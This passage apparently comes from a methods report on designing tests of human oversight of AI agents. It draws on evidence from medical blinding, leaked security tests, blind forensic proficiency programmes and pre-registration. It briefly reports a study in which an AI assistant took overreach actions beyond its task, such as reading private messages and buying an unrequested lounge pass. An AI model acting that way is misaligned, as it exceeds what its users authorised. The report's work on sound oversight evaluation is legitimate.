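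| Pitre and colleagues | Between trials | Assessors | 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96) | Low |
| Pitre and colleagues | Between trials, adjusted for other features | Assessors | 1.04 (0.88 to 1.22) | Very low |

The rows are not independent, because the reviews include many of the same studies. For example, the last row comes from a single study with the same 46 meta-analyses and 397 trials as MetaBLIND.

Part of the disagreement may come from misclassified trials. Kahan, Rehal and Cro (2015), in *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, examined 125 trials in leading medical journals in which at least some of the people involved were unblinded and somebody had to assess the outcome. About half of the reports (51%) did not mention whether the assessors were blinded. Researchers who compare between trials have to guess in such cases or count them as unblinded,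 so they will misclassify some trials. If these errors are unrelated to the results, they make the two groups look more alike than they are and push the ratio towards 1. Comparisons within trials avoid this problem because the researchers know who was blinded.

Other differences between trials can also hide the effect of unblinded assessment. Moustgaard's team suggest that trials run under everyday conditions, with a broad mix of patients and little control over whether they follow the treatment, may use less blinding and also find smaller benefits, which would offset the exaggeration by unblinded assessors. Adjusting for allocation concealment, missing data, trial size and patient blinding, one at a time, barely changed the result, but the team could not adjust for features that nobody had recorded.

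Comparisons within trials rely on the few trials that use both blinded and unblinded assessors, and these may be unusual. Some researchers may add a blinded assessor because they suspect that the unblinded one is biased, which would make 0.64 too extreme as an average for medicine. Comparisons between trials can also leave out the cases that matter most. If everyone in a field considers blinding essential, its meta-analyses contain no unblinded trials to compare.

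The reviews conflict less than they appear to from the ratios 0.64 and 1.01. The newer within-trial estimate is 0.86 and fairly precise, and a ratio between 0.86 and 0.92 would fit both that estimate and MetaBLIND's. The within-trial comparisons are good evidence that unblinded assessors can bias a result, but MetaBLIND is a reason to doubt that the average bias is as large as 36%. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that trials keep using blinding until someone repeats their study.

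### Which person in an oversight test these figures describe

A medical assessor corresponds to the adjudicator in an oversight test, not to the operator, because both judge results that somebody else produced. Just as the assessor should not know which treatment the patient had, the adjudicator should not know which dashboard the operator used or whether the operator helped to build the agent.

The operator has no good counterpart in these trials. In a comparison of two dashboards, the operator resembles the patient, because both receive the thing under test. But patients who know they are taking the real drug have not learned the answer to a question they will be tested on. An informed operator is more like a doctor who reads a scan after seeing the biopsy result. Pitre and colleagues excluded studies of diagnosis, and the other reviews also concern the effects of treatments, so their ratios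 cannot show how much an operator's score rises when the operator knows the fault. Perfectly blinding the adjudicator would not have changed the refund engineers' score of 20 out of 20.

The comparison with patients does hold when evaluators ask operators for their opinion, such as how much a new dashboard helped. An operator who knows which dashboard is new may rate it more highly, just as patients may report less pain when they know they have had the real treatment. One review covered by Page and colleagues looked at trials that randomly assigned patients to a blinded or an unblinded version of the same comparison. Unblinded patients exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations. A comparison between trials gave a figure of 0.15, so the size of the bias is uncertain here as well.

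The risk of bias from unblinded adjudicators depends on what they have to judge. Scoring a choice among four buttons leaves little room for judgment, as with recording a death, while scoring an explanation in the operator's own words leaves more, as with deciding whether a patient's angina has improved. A claim about diagnosis is more ambitious and usually needs such explanations, so the tests that support it are more exposed to this bias.

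An adjudicator from outside the team is easier to blind. In the trials that Kahan's team examined, independent assessors, who were not otherwise involved with the patients, were blinded in 15 of 21 trials (71%), while doctors and carers who treated the patients were blinded in 6 of 25 (24%). Independence did not guarantee blinding, since independent assessors were unblinded in one of the 21 trials and five gave no information on blinding. But a doctor who prescribed the treatment already knows what it was, and an engineer who injected the fault or trained the operators is in the same position.

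Almost no evidence of this kind exists for analysts. Page and colleagues found no study that could estimate the effect of blinding them. Pitre and colleagues later found one with usable data, which suggested little or no effect, but they rated the certainty of that evidence as very low. The case for blinding analysts therefore rests on the reasoning that they make choices and may prefer one answer.

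### When developers evaluate their own systems

Developers who evaluate their own system can influence every step of the evaluation, from the choice of users and tasks to the decision to publish, whereas an unblinded assessor affects one step. Studies of clinical decision support are a relevant comparison because, like oversight tests, they examine a person and a computer system together. The software advises doctors, for example on drug doses or overdue tests, and evaluators measure whether the doctors then perform better.

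A 2005 systematic review of 100 studies of clinical decision support systems found that doctors' performance improved in 62 of the 97 studies that measured it (64%). Studies run by the software's developers reported success in 74% of cases, against 28% for studies by other people. The odds ratio is (0.74/0.26) / (0.28/0.72), or about 7.3. The three percentages imply that developers ran more than three quarters of the studies, so the overall figure mostly reflects their results.

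Each percentage counts the studies that reported an improvement of any size, so the gap does not mean that developers exaggerated the benefit by a factor of 2.6. The two groups also evaluated different systems in different hospitals. Systems that prompted doctors automatically succeeded more often (73%) than those that doctors had to switch on (47%). If developers tested more systems with automatic prompts, part of their advantage came from the prompts.

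In a master's thesis at McMaster University on why some of these systems succeed and others fail, Roshanov tried to account for such differences. Systems were again more likely to succeed when their developers evaluated them. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 1.66 to 11.44, with a midpoint of about 4.4 on the log scale. The result held under different statistical methods and after adjustment for other factors that could affect success. Those factors are therefore unlikely to explain all of the advantage, but its size is very uncertain.

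### Do developers simply implement better?

Developers may get better results because they run the system better. They know how to install it, can repair faults quickly, and can explain to a sceptical doctor why a warning appeared. They may also have built the software for the hospital where they tested it, whereas outsiders often test a product designed for somewhere else. If this explanation is right, the developers' higher success rate reflects a real improvement in the performance of the doctors who used their systems.

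A difference that remains after adjustments like Roshanov's could reflect either bias or unrecorded help from the developers. Researchers can adjust for whether a system prompts doctors automatically, because published papers usually mention it, but it is much harder to find out how quickly the developers answered the telephone.

If developers implement the system better, their advantage should remain when independent adjudicators score the results without knowing who ran the system, and it should shrink when the developers leave and local staff take over. If developers choose favourable measures or score generously, the advantage should shrink when someone else scores the results or when evaluators fix the measures in advance. If developers publish only their successes, it should shrink once researchers include unpublished studies. The percentages from 2005 and Roshanov's interval do not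 distinguish between these possibilities.

A single experiment could measure bias in scoring separately from better implementation. Suppose a company sells a dashboard for overseeing refund agents. Its developers install the dashboard at ten randomly chosen customers and train the operators there, while an outside firm does the same at ten others. Both the developers and a blinded adjudicator then score every operator's written diagnoses. The results might look like this:

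| Who installed the dashboard and trained operators | Diagnoses correct, scored by blinded adjudicator | Diagnoses correct, scored by developers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 60% | 70% |
| Outside firm | 50% | 53% |

In these invented figures, better implementation raises the result from 50% to 60%. The developers' scoring adds another 10 points at their own sites but only 3 at the others. A typical developer-run evaluation would report 70% and a typical independent one 50%, and readers could not tell from those two numbers how much of the 20-point gap came from better implementation.

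Bias is still a plausible part of the explanation for decision support, because allegiance changed the forensic experts' scores even though they had nothing to implement. Better implementation is also plausible. In studies of AI oversight, developers have found and fixed faults in their own software during a trial, as Moreira did, and an outside evaluator might have taken longer to do so.

Under either explanation, a company that buys the dashboard should expect less than the developers report. If the 70% depends on the developers' presence, it lacks external validity for that company, whose operators will work without them. It lacks internal validity for everyone if it depends on generous scoring. Which explanation is right matters to a company whose own developers will keep running the system, because it can expect to keep any benefit that comes from better implementation.

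### How large the bias could be in an oversight test

Medical ratios can give a sense of scale for the adjudicator's bias. Suppose a blinded adjudicator would accept 40 of 100 diagnoses from operators with an old dashboard and 50 of 100 from operators with a new one. An unblinded adjudicator scores the old dashboard in the same way but is biased about the new one:

| Ratio of odds ratios | Apparent success with the new dashboard |
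|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 50% |
| 0.86 (within trials, Pitre's team) | 54% |
| 0.64 (within trials, Hróbjartsson's team) | 61% |

The true improvement is 10 percentage points, but the test would show 14 or 21. If the medical averages applied here, an unblinded adjudicator could make a modest improvement look about twice as large, but would be unlikely to produce an impressive result when there was no real improvement.

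An individual test could be much further off than the average. In the 21 trials with both kinds of assessor, the ratio ranged from 0.02 to 14.4, though much of that range is probably chance. Savović and colleagues estimated the variation beyond chance and found it larger for subjective outcomes than for objective ones. Their central estimates imply that 95% of poorly blinded trials with subjective outcomes have a ratio between about 0.47 and 1.47. In the example, the new dashboard's apparent success would then be anywhere from 40%, no better than the old one, to 68%. Hróbjartsson and colleagues therefore advise against using their average to correct the result of a single trial. Using it to correct an oversight test would also mean applying an average from medicine to an adjudicator whose loyalties and expectations may be quite different.

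The ratio of odds ratios is less useful for the many oversight tests that report a single success rate without a comparison. The ratio reflects only the extra leniency towards one group, because leniency shared by both groups cancels out. When there is only one group, all of the leniency affects the result. Unblinded medical assessors recorded 18% to 35% fewer failures than blinded ones, depending on the group. If adjudicators did the same for operators who truly failed in 60 of 100 trials, they would record 39 to 49 failures, and a success rate of 40% would appear as 51% to 61%.

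Evaluators should also not add a separate allowance for developer involvement on top of one for unblinded adjudication. Developers who run their own evaluation often score it too, so the advantage found in the decision-support studies may already include the effect of unblinded scoring. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* (Saltaji, Armijo-Olivo and colleagues, 2018) illustrates a similar problem in dental and oral health trials. Benefits were 0.19 standard deviations larger in trials that had not blinded both patients and assessors, but we cannot tell from that figure alone how much of the difference came from each group. Likewise, if a developer-run oversight test with informed operators and an unblinded adjudicator produced a much higher score than a later independent test of the same system, we could not tell from the scores alone how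 much of the gap came from the operators and how much from the adjudicator.

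## Announced and unannounced tests in working organisations

Guards, airport screeners and laboratory analysts resemble an operator who knows the fault in advance more closely than anyone in a medical trial does. Their job is to notice or identify something, their employers test them with staged attacks or prepared samples, and they sometimes learn about a test beforehand. Much of the evidence comes from official investigations and laboratories' own records. The investigations show in detail how people find out about tests beforehand, but only some of the laboratory studies compare performance with and without that knowledge.

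### Guards who had watched the attack

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, makes parts for nuclear weapons and stores enriched uranium for the US Department of Energy (DOE). A live exercise against mock attackers there cost $50,000 to $85,000, so the site simulated attacks on a computer and tested only some of them with real guards. On 26 June 2003 the guards faced four mock attacks and won all four, although the simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two.

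The site manager suspected a leak and asked for an investigation. Inspectors confirmed that two of the guards had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004). The two denied that this had affected what they did or told others. But when the inspectors watched the simulations, they saw that certain events would reveal which attack was beginning. All the guards presumably knew that an exercise was under way, because participants wear laser equipment that registers simulated gunshots. A guard who recognised the scenario also knew the target, which corresponds to level 5 on the scale of operator knowledge.

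The inspectors called the results "tainted" and advised against relying on them. The site had wanted realistic data for its security plan, but the four wins didn't show how the guards would have done without the leak. The leak was discovered because the manager could compare the result with a prediction. Such a prediction can be wrong, so a surprising success is only a reason to look further. But if the simulations had predicted four wins, the same leak might have gone unnoticed. Likewise, a company that expects its engineers to catch every wrong refund will not be suspicious when they catch 20 out of 20.

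The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several said that contractor managers had been revealing details of the tests since the mid-1980s, including which building and wall the attackers would target and whether they would create a diversion. Before one exercise around the end of 2000, guards reportedly had about three weeks to prepare. Interviewees also described tricks that required little knowledge of the scenario, such as replacing scheduled guards with better-prepared ones, keeping six or seven extra armed guards on standby, or smearing mud over the laser sensors.

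The inspectors considered this testimony credible but found no documents to support it, and two employees named by witnesses denied leaking anything. They explained that training and tests both focused on the site's most vulnerable areas, so a colleague could mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. Evaluations of AI oversight can be ambiguous in the same way if a company trains its operators on the faults it considers most likely and then injects those faults.

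The contractor, Wackenhut, supplied the guards and helped plan the tests, and DOE based the company's fee partly on its performance. The inspectors recommended that officials reconsider this double role and put stronger barriers between planners and guards. Without managerial independence, blinding can easily fail, because the people who know the scenario and the people who should not know it have the same employer and a shared interest in the result.

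In 2012, after a security breach at Y-12, guards at the site obtained the questions to a written test in advance, according to the Associated Press' *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test*. Friedman (2012), the Department of Energy's inspector general, examined the leak in *Review of the Compromise of Security Test Materials* and concluded that similar leaks may have gone undiscovered at other sites.

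### Warnings to airport screeners

Between August 2003 and May 2004, control-room staff at San Francisco International Airport followed undercover testers by camera and on foot, and told checkpoint screeners where the testers were and what they looked like. According to the US Department of Homeland Security Office of Inspector General's *Review of Allegations Regarding San Francisco International Airport* (2006), this began after a real security breach in February 2003 led to the evacuation of the airport's largest terminal, at an estimated cost of $800,000, and journalists then ran an unauthorised test of their own. Managers wanted the control room to be able to react immediately, which was a reason to watch the testers but not to describe them to the screeners being tested.

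In May 2004 a control-room employee refused to pass on more descriptions, and the screening contractor ordered its staff to stop. But checkpoint supervisors still heard when a test was starting until January 2005, which put them at roughly level 3 instead of level 5. The investigation began only after a screener complained by letter in November 2004. The inspectors concluded that the warnings had distorted their results and might have hidden a need for more training, more staff or better equipment.

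In the second case, in 2006, DHS inspectors had just tested the third of 14 airports when the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for airport screening, emailed a "Notice of Possible Security Test" to 388 of its staff. The email said that the testers changed the dates on boarding passes, and it described a woman whose identity card showed someone else. A senior official recalled it within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had read it, including four at airports the inspectors had yet to test.

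The TSA argued that nobody had shown any harm to the tests, that the information had come from outside the agency, and that the duty officer had feared the testers were impostors. The inspectors rejected the last explanation because nobody had alerted the FBI or the TSA's own intelligence staff (DHS Office of Inspector General, *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods*, 2009). They did not show that any screener had used the warning. Their stronger complaint was that the TSA had not told them about the warning, so they could not change their testers or methods for the remaining 11 airports. A warning that reaches staff unevenly also makes comparisons unreliable, since one airport may look better than another only because its staff had read the email.

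The inspectors began this investigation at a congressman's request in November 2007, more than 18 months after the email. By then they were also looking for advance warnings at six airports, after finding them in San Francisco and in Jackson, Mississippi, according to AviationPros' *Investigation looks at airport-screener testing* (2007). The test results did not reveal the San Francisco leak or the email. Evaluators who have not heard of a leak therefore have only weak evidence that none occurred.

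### The same sample, declared and disguised

None of these cases shows how the same people would have done without the warning. That comparison is easier to make with laboratories, because organisers can divide one sample and send it to the same laboratory twice, once as a declared proficiency test and once undeclared, disguised as ordinary work. In the declared test, the laboratory knows that the sample is a test but not what it contains.

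In *Comparison of laboratory performance with blind and mail-distributed proficiency testing samples*, LaMotte, Guerrant and colleagues (1977) prepared urine samples containing drugs. Hospitals and methadone centres sent some of them to their usual laboratories as if they came from patients, and the same laboratories received identical samples in a declared test. According to Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, the laboratories missed drugs and falsely reported drugs more often when the samples were disguised. *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (1988), a pilot study with 50 commercial laboratories, also found more apparent misses with disguised samples, though the organisers had considerable difficulty carrying out that part of the study.

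*Status of drugs-of-abuse testing in urine* (1987) objects to some of this early work. It reports that laboratories could test accurately for drugs at the concentrations at which they accepted business, and suggests that earlier studies had marked them down for missing smaller amounts than their methods were designed to detect. This would make laboratories look worse than they were, but would not by itself explain why they did better on declared samples than on identical undeclared ones. They could have switched to more sensitive methods for declared samples. The difference would then be a real effect of the announcement, but would not mean that laboratories were careless with patients' samples.

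A laboratory may also analyse a declared sample several times and report the average, although it analyses routine samples once, as *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* points out. Anecdotally, some laboratories stop other work to concentrate on the test.

These comparisons capture only part of the refund engineers' advantage, because an analyst who knows a sample is a test still has to find out what is in it. The extra errors in disguised samples therefore reflect lower effort or different procedures. Evaluators who announce each oversight test but keep the fault secret should expect a similar distortion. These studies do not estimate the further effect of telling operators the fault.

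Test samples disguised as patient specimens are not always acceptable. *Methodologies and Strategies in Laboratory Practice Research* (Hearn, 1995) describes how researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention studied whether declared HIV tests reflected laboratories' routine work. They rejected disguised samples, partly because false cases could have disrupted monitoring of the epidemic. Instead, they collected two specimens from each real patient. One went to the laboratory as usual, so its staff did not know that anyone would check the result. A reference laboratory divided the other, tested one part, sent another to the first laboratory as a declared test, and kept a third part frozen in case the results disagreed.

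This design uses real cases and harms nobody, but it needs many cases. Expecting an error rate of 0.5%, the researchers calculated that they needed 8,000 samples for a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.5 percentage points. Oversight evaluators looking for larger differences would need far fewer. To distinguish a detection rate of 40% from one of 60% with the same power, they would need about 130 independent trials in each condition.

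### Disguised cases in a crime laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center, which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, has mixed disguised cases into its work since 2015. A quality division outside the laboratory sections invents a suspect and an offence, prepares the evidence, and submits it as the police would. By 2018 the Center aimed to make such cases 5% of each section's work. Some are clean trials, such as the 89 of 317 disguised blood samples submitted by July 2018 that contained no alcohol, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis*.

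Analysts earn a gift card for recognising a disguised case and lose $1 for wrongly identifying one, and they have to give their reasons. Hundl and colleagues report how many cases analysts had recognised by the end of 2018:

| Section | Disguised cases completed | Recognised | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood and urine | 381 | 13 | 3% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 11% |
| Fingerprint comparison | 107 | 1 | 1% |
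| Developing fingerprints | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 12% |
| DNA, digital devices, audio and video | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 861 | 51 | 6% |

(The table leaves out 40 checks of a colleague's firearms conclusions, because the examiners knew that these were blind checks.)

Forensic staff recognised the test cases from small details. The handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, a crowbar had fingerprints where nobody would hold it, and two neighbouring analysts noticed that their drug samples were nearly identical. One examiner correctly identified a test because a gun "smelled familiar", although she had never examined it before. Operators of an AI system may notice similar clues, such as an invented customer whose order history is too tidy.

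The 6% is a minimum, because analysts may not have reported every suspicion. But occasional recognition would not invalidate a test. If operators succeeded in 40% of the trials they did not recognise as tests and in all those they did, a 6% recognition rate would raise their overall success rate only to 44%. Evaluators can also report the recognised trials separately if operators say which ones they recognised.

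Analysts completed all the disguised cases satisfactorily, which seems to conflict with the higher error rates LaMotte's team found. The two results are hard to compare because the laboratories did different work 40 years apart. The Houston figures also include no matching set of declared samples, so they cannot show whether analysts do better when they know about a test.

Neuman, Hundl and colleagues (2022), in *Blind testing in firearms*, report on examiners who compared bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun. The examiners never declared a false match or a false exclusion. However, in 225 of 558 determinations (40%) they answered "inconclusive" even though each pair had a definite true answer, and the laboratory counts this response as "satisfactory" if it is technically sound. They gave it for 31% of the true matches and 74% of the true non-matches.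 The absence of false matches is reassuring, but with only 143 non-matching pairs, the true false-match rate could still be up to about 2%, or more if errors tend to cluster within cases.

### The costs of not telling operators

An undeclared test can harm people who have nothing to do with it. If the refund company secretly gave its live agent an outdated policy, real customers would receive the wrong amount whenever an operator missed the fault. The company could use invented customers instead, or hold every affected payment until someone who knows about the test has checked it. The Houston laboratory takes similar precautions by searching its volunteers' fingerprints only in a local database, under false names, and keeping test DNA profiles out of the national database. It also tells police officers when it has used their names on a test request, so they are not confused if an analyst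 calls.

Tests can also endanger the testers, since someone who tries to smuggle a weapon through a checkpoint may meet armed police. The DHS Office of Inspector General therefore recommends advance notice for airport police and the TSA's security director at the airport, but not for other managers or supervisors. This informs the people who can stop a dangerous test but not the people being tested. Anyone who knows about the test could still leak it, so evaluators should know who they are.

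Operators may also take a real emergency for a test. Suppose 1% of the refund agent's decisions are faulty and the company plants faults in another 5%. Five out of six faults are then tests. An operator who realises this may block a payment but not bother to warn anyone that the agent is malfunctioning. Threat Image Projection reduces this risk by showing screeners at once whether an item was fictional. Without such feedback, operators need a rule to treat every fault as real until an authorised person tells them otherwise. Houston's $1 penalty gives analysts a small reason not to dismiss a real case as a test.

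Staff can also make the opposite mistake and take a test for a real emergency. The TSA's explanation for its email did not convince the inspectors, but staff who see strangers with false papers ought to raise the alarm. Similarly, an operator who mistakes an injected fault for a real one might shut down the refund agent for every customer. Someone who can quickly confirm that it is a test and restore the service has to be available throughout.

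The harm unannounced tests do to consent and trust is harder to measure. Staff may reasonably resent an employer who deceives them, especially if a bad result affects their pay. *Perceptions of blind proficiency testing among latent print examiners*, a survey of 338 fingerprint examiners, found that they had no particularly strong opinions about unannounced tests. Examiners whose laboratories used them were significantly more positive than those whose laboratories did not. Experience with the tests may have reassured them, but laboratories with more willing staff may also be more likely to introduce the tests.

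### General consent and what it leaves operators knowing

The usual compromise is to ask operators for general consent to unannounced tests during ordinary work. The company tells them what it will do with the results, but not when a test will take place or what it will contain. The Houston Forensic Science Center (2016) came close to this when it announced publicly that analysts in five sections would not know whether they were working on a real case or a test. A company that wants consent still has to ask for it, because operators can know about a programme without agreeing to it.

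General consent leaves operators at level 2, where they know that tests occur. They may also know roughly how often, and past tests may have taught them which faults the evaluators tend to use. Hundl and colleagues acknowledge that their gift cards made analysts unusually alert to the programme. Some of this alertness may benefit ordinary work, but analysts who look for signs of a test, such as neat handwriting, do not necessarily examine the evidence more carefully. The results come from people who expected occasional tests, so operators in an organisation that never tests them may not do as well.

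### What real work adds to a test, and what it takes away

Tests during ordinary work can reveal failures outside the task being tested. In Hearn's HIV study, 7% of samples produced incomplete data, mainly because tubes broke or reports never arrived. In one of Houston's disguised drug cases, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a ticked box requesting fingerprint work, and the laboratory added a third check. An announced test of only the drug analysis would probably have missed that error.

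Houston's fingerprint results show why it matters which part of the process failed. In 144 disguised cases containing 376 prints, examiners reported no match for 41% of the prints even though the source was in the database, according to CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics. Examiners wrongly rejected a match only twice when the database search had returned the right person. Most of the misses therefore arose before the examiner's final comparison, so more careful comparison would not have prevented them. The equivalent in an oversight test would be a fault that never appeared on the operator's screen.

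Evaluators lose some control over the cases in return, and sometimes they do not know the right answer. Houston's quality division accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine, and the analyst correctly reported both drugs. In the firearms programme, nobody could establish the right answer for 12 bullet comparisons, because the evaluators had not marked the bullets or the invisible ink had rubbed off. A refund company could likewise have the wrong answer for a trial if its injected policy failed to load, or if the agent made a real error during a clean trial. It would need to record what the agent did in each trial.

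Field tests preserve the real workload, but they keep failures rare only if evaluators inject very few, which makes results slow to arrive. Houston aimed for one disguised firearms case a month and completed 51 in five and a half years. Neuman and colleagues deliberately made many of these cases difficult, which revealed more about the limits of the method but means that the share of inconclusive answers may not represent ordinary work. An operator who reviews 200 refund decisions a day, with faults planted in 1% of them, would need 65 working days to complete 130 trials with a fault. Planting faults in 10% would cut this to under seven days, but the operator would then encounter faults ten times as often.

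## What fixing the decision options in advance protects, and what it gives away

The Houston firearms examiners' measured accuracy depends on how the laboratory counts their "inconclusive" answers. Oversight tests also produce responses that are neither clearly right nor wrong, and evaluators can decide how to score them before or after seeing them.

Suppose the refund company replaces its two engineers with outside operators who know nothing about the old policy. The operators face 12 trials in which the agent proposes a refund that the current policy forbids. In five trials they press "roll back", which is plainly right, and in three they approve the refund. In the other four they press "escalate" but leave the field for the cause empty. The success rate depends on what the evaluators do with those four:

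| Treatment of the four escalations | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 5 of 12 | 42% |
| Leave them out as unclear | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Count them as successes | 9 of 12 | 75% |

Each rule is defensible. Escalating kept the wrong payment from going out, and most companies want unsure operators to ask for help. But an operator who names no cause has given no evidence of a diagnosis, so the 75% can support a claim about containment, not diagnosis. An evaluator who chooses the rule after counting already knows which one gives 75%, and may sincerely find the argument for that rule more convincing.

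Pre-registration means making a dated record of the design, the decision options and the scoring rules before collecting any data. The refund evaluators would then have to choose among the three rules before they knew which gave the most flattering score. They might also notice that under the lenient rule, an operator who escalates every case without reading it scores 100%.

### What to register

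The record should list the options and what each one does. Rolling back, for example, does not help if the previous configuration also contained the old policy. The record should also include a copy of what the operator sees at each decision. The fault is harder to find if the purchase date appears only after a click than if it is on the main screen, so moving the date between sessions changes the test even if the scoring rules stay the same.

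The answer key has to cover every trial, including the clean ones. Writing it out exposes cases that nobody had thought about:

| Policy the agent is using | Proposed refund | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 45 days after purchase | Roll back | Block, escalate | Approve |
| Old | 20 days after purchase | Approve, roll back | Escalate | Block |
| Current | 20 days after purchase | Approve | None | Block, roll back, escalate |

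In the middle row, the agent has the wrong policy but proposes a refund that both policies allow. An operator who approves it has treated the customer correctly and could not have seen the fault from that decision. Counting the trial as a missed failure would understate the operator's ability, and counting it as a success would overstate it. Evaluators could leave such trials out of the detection rate, provided they say so beforehand.

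The scoring key also needs a rule for partial responses. An operator who blocks a wrong refund but leaves the agent free to make the next wrong payment might get credit for containment but not for diagnosis.

What happens when an operator runs out of time can matter more than it seems. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements, some with an AI assistant and some without. Students had ten minutes per case, and the website marked any unfinished requirement as "satisfied". Only 89 of the 1,428 judgments in each group concerned a real defect. A student who marked nothing and let the time expire on every case would therefore have scored about 94%, which matches the average of the students with the assistant and is higher than the 88% of those without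 it. The study also reports how many defects each group caught, and this student would have caught none. For the refund test, the record should give the time limit, what happens to the payment when time runs out, and how the trial is then scored.

The same study shows how an ambiguous answer can reasonably be scored in two ways. The people who prepared its answer key could label a requirement "unclear". When Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant, they counted these labels as "not satisfied", because the assistant should flag anything doubtful. When they estimated how often the court had wrongly granted judgment, they did not count them as errors, to make the estimate a lower bound. The choice hardly affected their results, because only 11 of 8,400 labels were unclear, but it decides the outcome of the refund test, where 4 of 12 responses are unclear.

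Finally, the evaluators have to name a primary measure, the one they will use to judge whether the test succeeded. Suppose a new dashboard makes no difference, and they compare it with the old one on five unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of showing a spurious improvement. The chance of at least one spurious improvement is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

### Whether registration changes results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on their primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

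Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have reported success in nearly half of the trials, not far below the earlier 57%.

However, registration coincided exactly with the change of period, so the comparison cannot separate its effect from those of other changes around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less for new treatments to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their design does not allow causal conclusions.

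In psychology, Scheel and colleagues (2021) compared ordinary papers with registered reports, which a journal reviews and decides whether to publish before the researchers collect any data, as *Practical routes to preregistration* explains. They found support for the first hypothesis tested in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers, according to van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) in *Preregistration in practice*. The gap overstates the effect of registration alone, because the journal has also promised to publish a registered report even if the result is disappointing, while many disappointing results from ordinary studies may never have been published.

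Research on extrasensory perception and psychokinesis was an early user of registered reports. *Registered reports* found that 8.4% of the statistical tests in the registered papers were significant, compared with 28.4% in unregistered papers. If these powers do not exist, about 5% of tests should be significant by chance at the usual threshold. The registered figure is consistent with that, but the unregistered figure is not. The 95% confidence interval for the registered figure runs from 4.0% to 16.8%.

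Ordinary pre-registration, without a journal's promise to publish, has a weaker record. Van den Akker and colleagues matched 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that were not pre-registered, and found positive results in 69% of the first group and 68% of the second. Researchers who choose to pre-register may differ from those who do not, and the team had to identify hypotheses differently in the two groups. The pre-registered studies were also larger, which makes real effects easier to detect, but adjusting for size did not reveal a difference in positive results.

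The level of detail may explain part of this. Brodeur and Cook, in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to their distribution. Studies that also had a complete analysis plan showed significantly less p-hacking (adjusting an analysis until the result becomes significant). More careful researchers may also be the ones who write complete plans, so this does not prove that the plans led to less p-hacking. But the refund test shows how a detailed plan could reduce it, because a registration that promised to measure "whether operators respond appropriately" would still allow any of the three rules for the escalations.

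### A registered study of people supervising an agent

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) analysed data from 113 people without software backgrounds, who each supervised an AI assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a lounge pass that nobody had asked for. Yan fixed these labels in advance and hid them from participants.

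One group approved or denied every action. In the second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money.

Yan had registered the outcomes, the grounds for excluding participants and the types of statistical model. The registered tests did not support the two main directional predictions. The rule-writers blocked 40% of overreach actions, compared with 60% in the group asked to approve every action and 54% in the group with the AI reviewer. After correcting for multiple comparisons, only the difference between 40% and 60% remained statistically reliable. Without a registration, a researcher with these results could have presented the drop in prompts, from 18 to about 11 per person, as the main finding.

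Registration also kept Yan from claiming that the three designs were equally good at getting the work done. Participants in every group let nearly all the necessary actions through, but failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. To claim that one design is no worse than another, researchers have to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest shortfall they would accept as unimportant, before seeing the data, and Yan had not registered one.

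Choosing the margin after seeing the results could change the study's conclusion. Yan had later recruited extra people for the rule-writing group only, so the paper repeats the analysis with the 94 participants from the initial random assignment. Among them, the rule-writers completed 0.7 percentage points more of the necessary actions than the group with the AI reviewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9 points fewer to 3.4 more. The rule-writers therefore count as no worse with a margin of 2 points, but not with a margin of 1.5. A company that wants to show that outside operators do as well as its own engineers faces the same problem and should register its margin in advance.

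Fixed options also limited what Yan could learn, because the interface recorded only whether participants allowed or denied an action. In the group that reviewed everything, 30 of 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, although the task did not include it. They may not have noticed that the call went beyond the task, or they may have noticed and been glad of it. Yan treats what the task authorised and what the participant wanted as separate standards, and says that the study cannot explain why people approved. The study is therefore good evidence that people approved actions beyond the task, but only weakly supports the claim that they failed to notice them.

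### What registration does not do

Pre-registration restricts what evaluators can change after they see the responses. It does not affect what operators know when they respond, so it does not blind an informed operator. Even if the refund evaluators had filed a complete, dated record with a public registry, the two engineers would still have scored 20 out of 20.

Blinded operators can lose their blinding by reading the registration, because it contains the faults and the answer key. Evaluators should store it somewhere that records the date and that operators can't access, and keep it private until the last trial is over.

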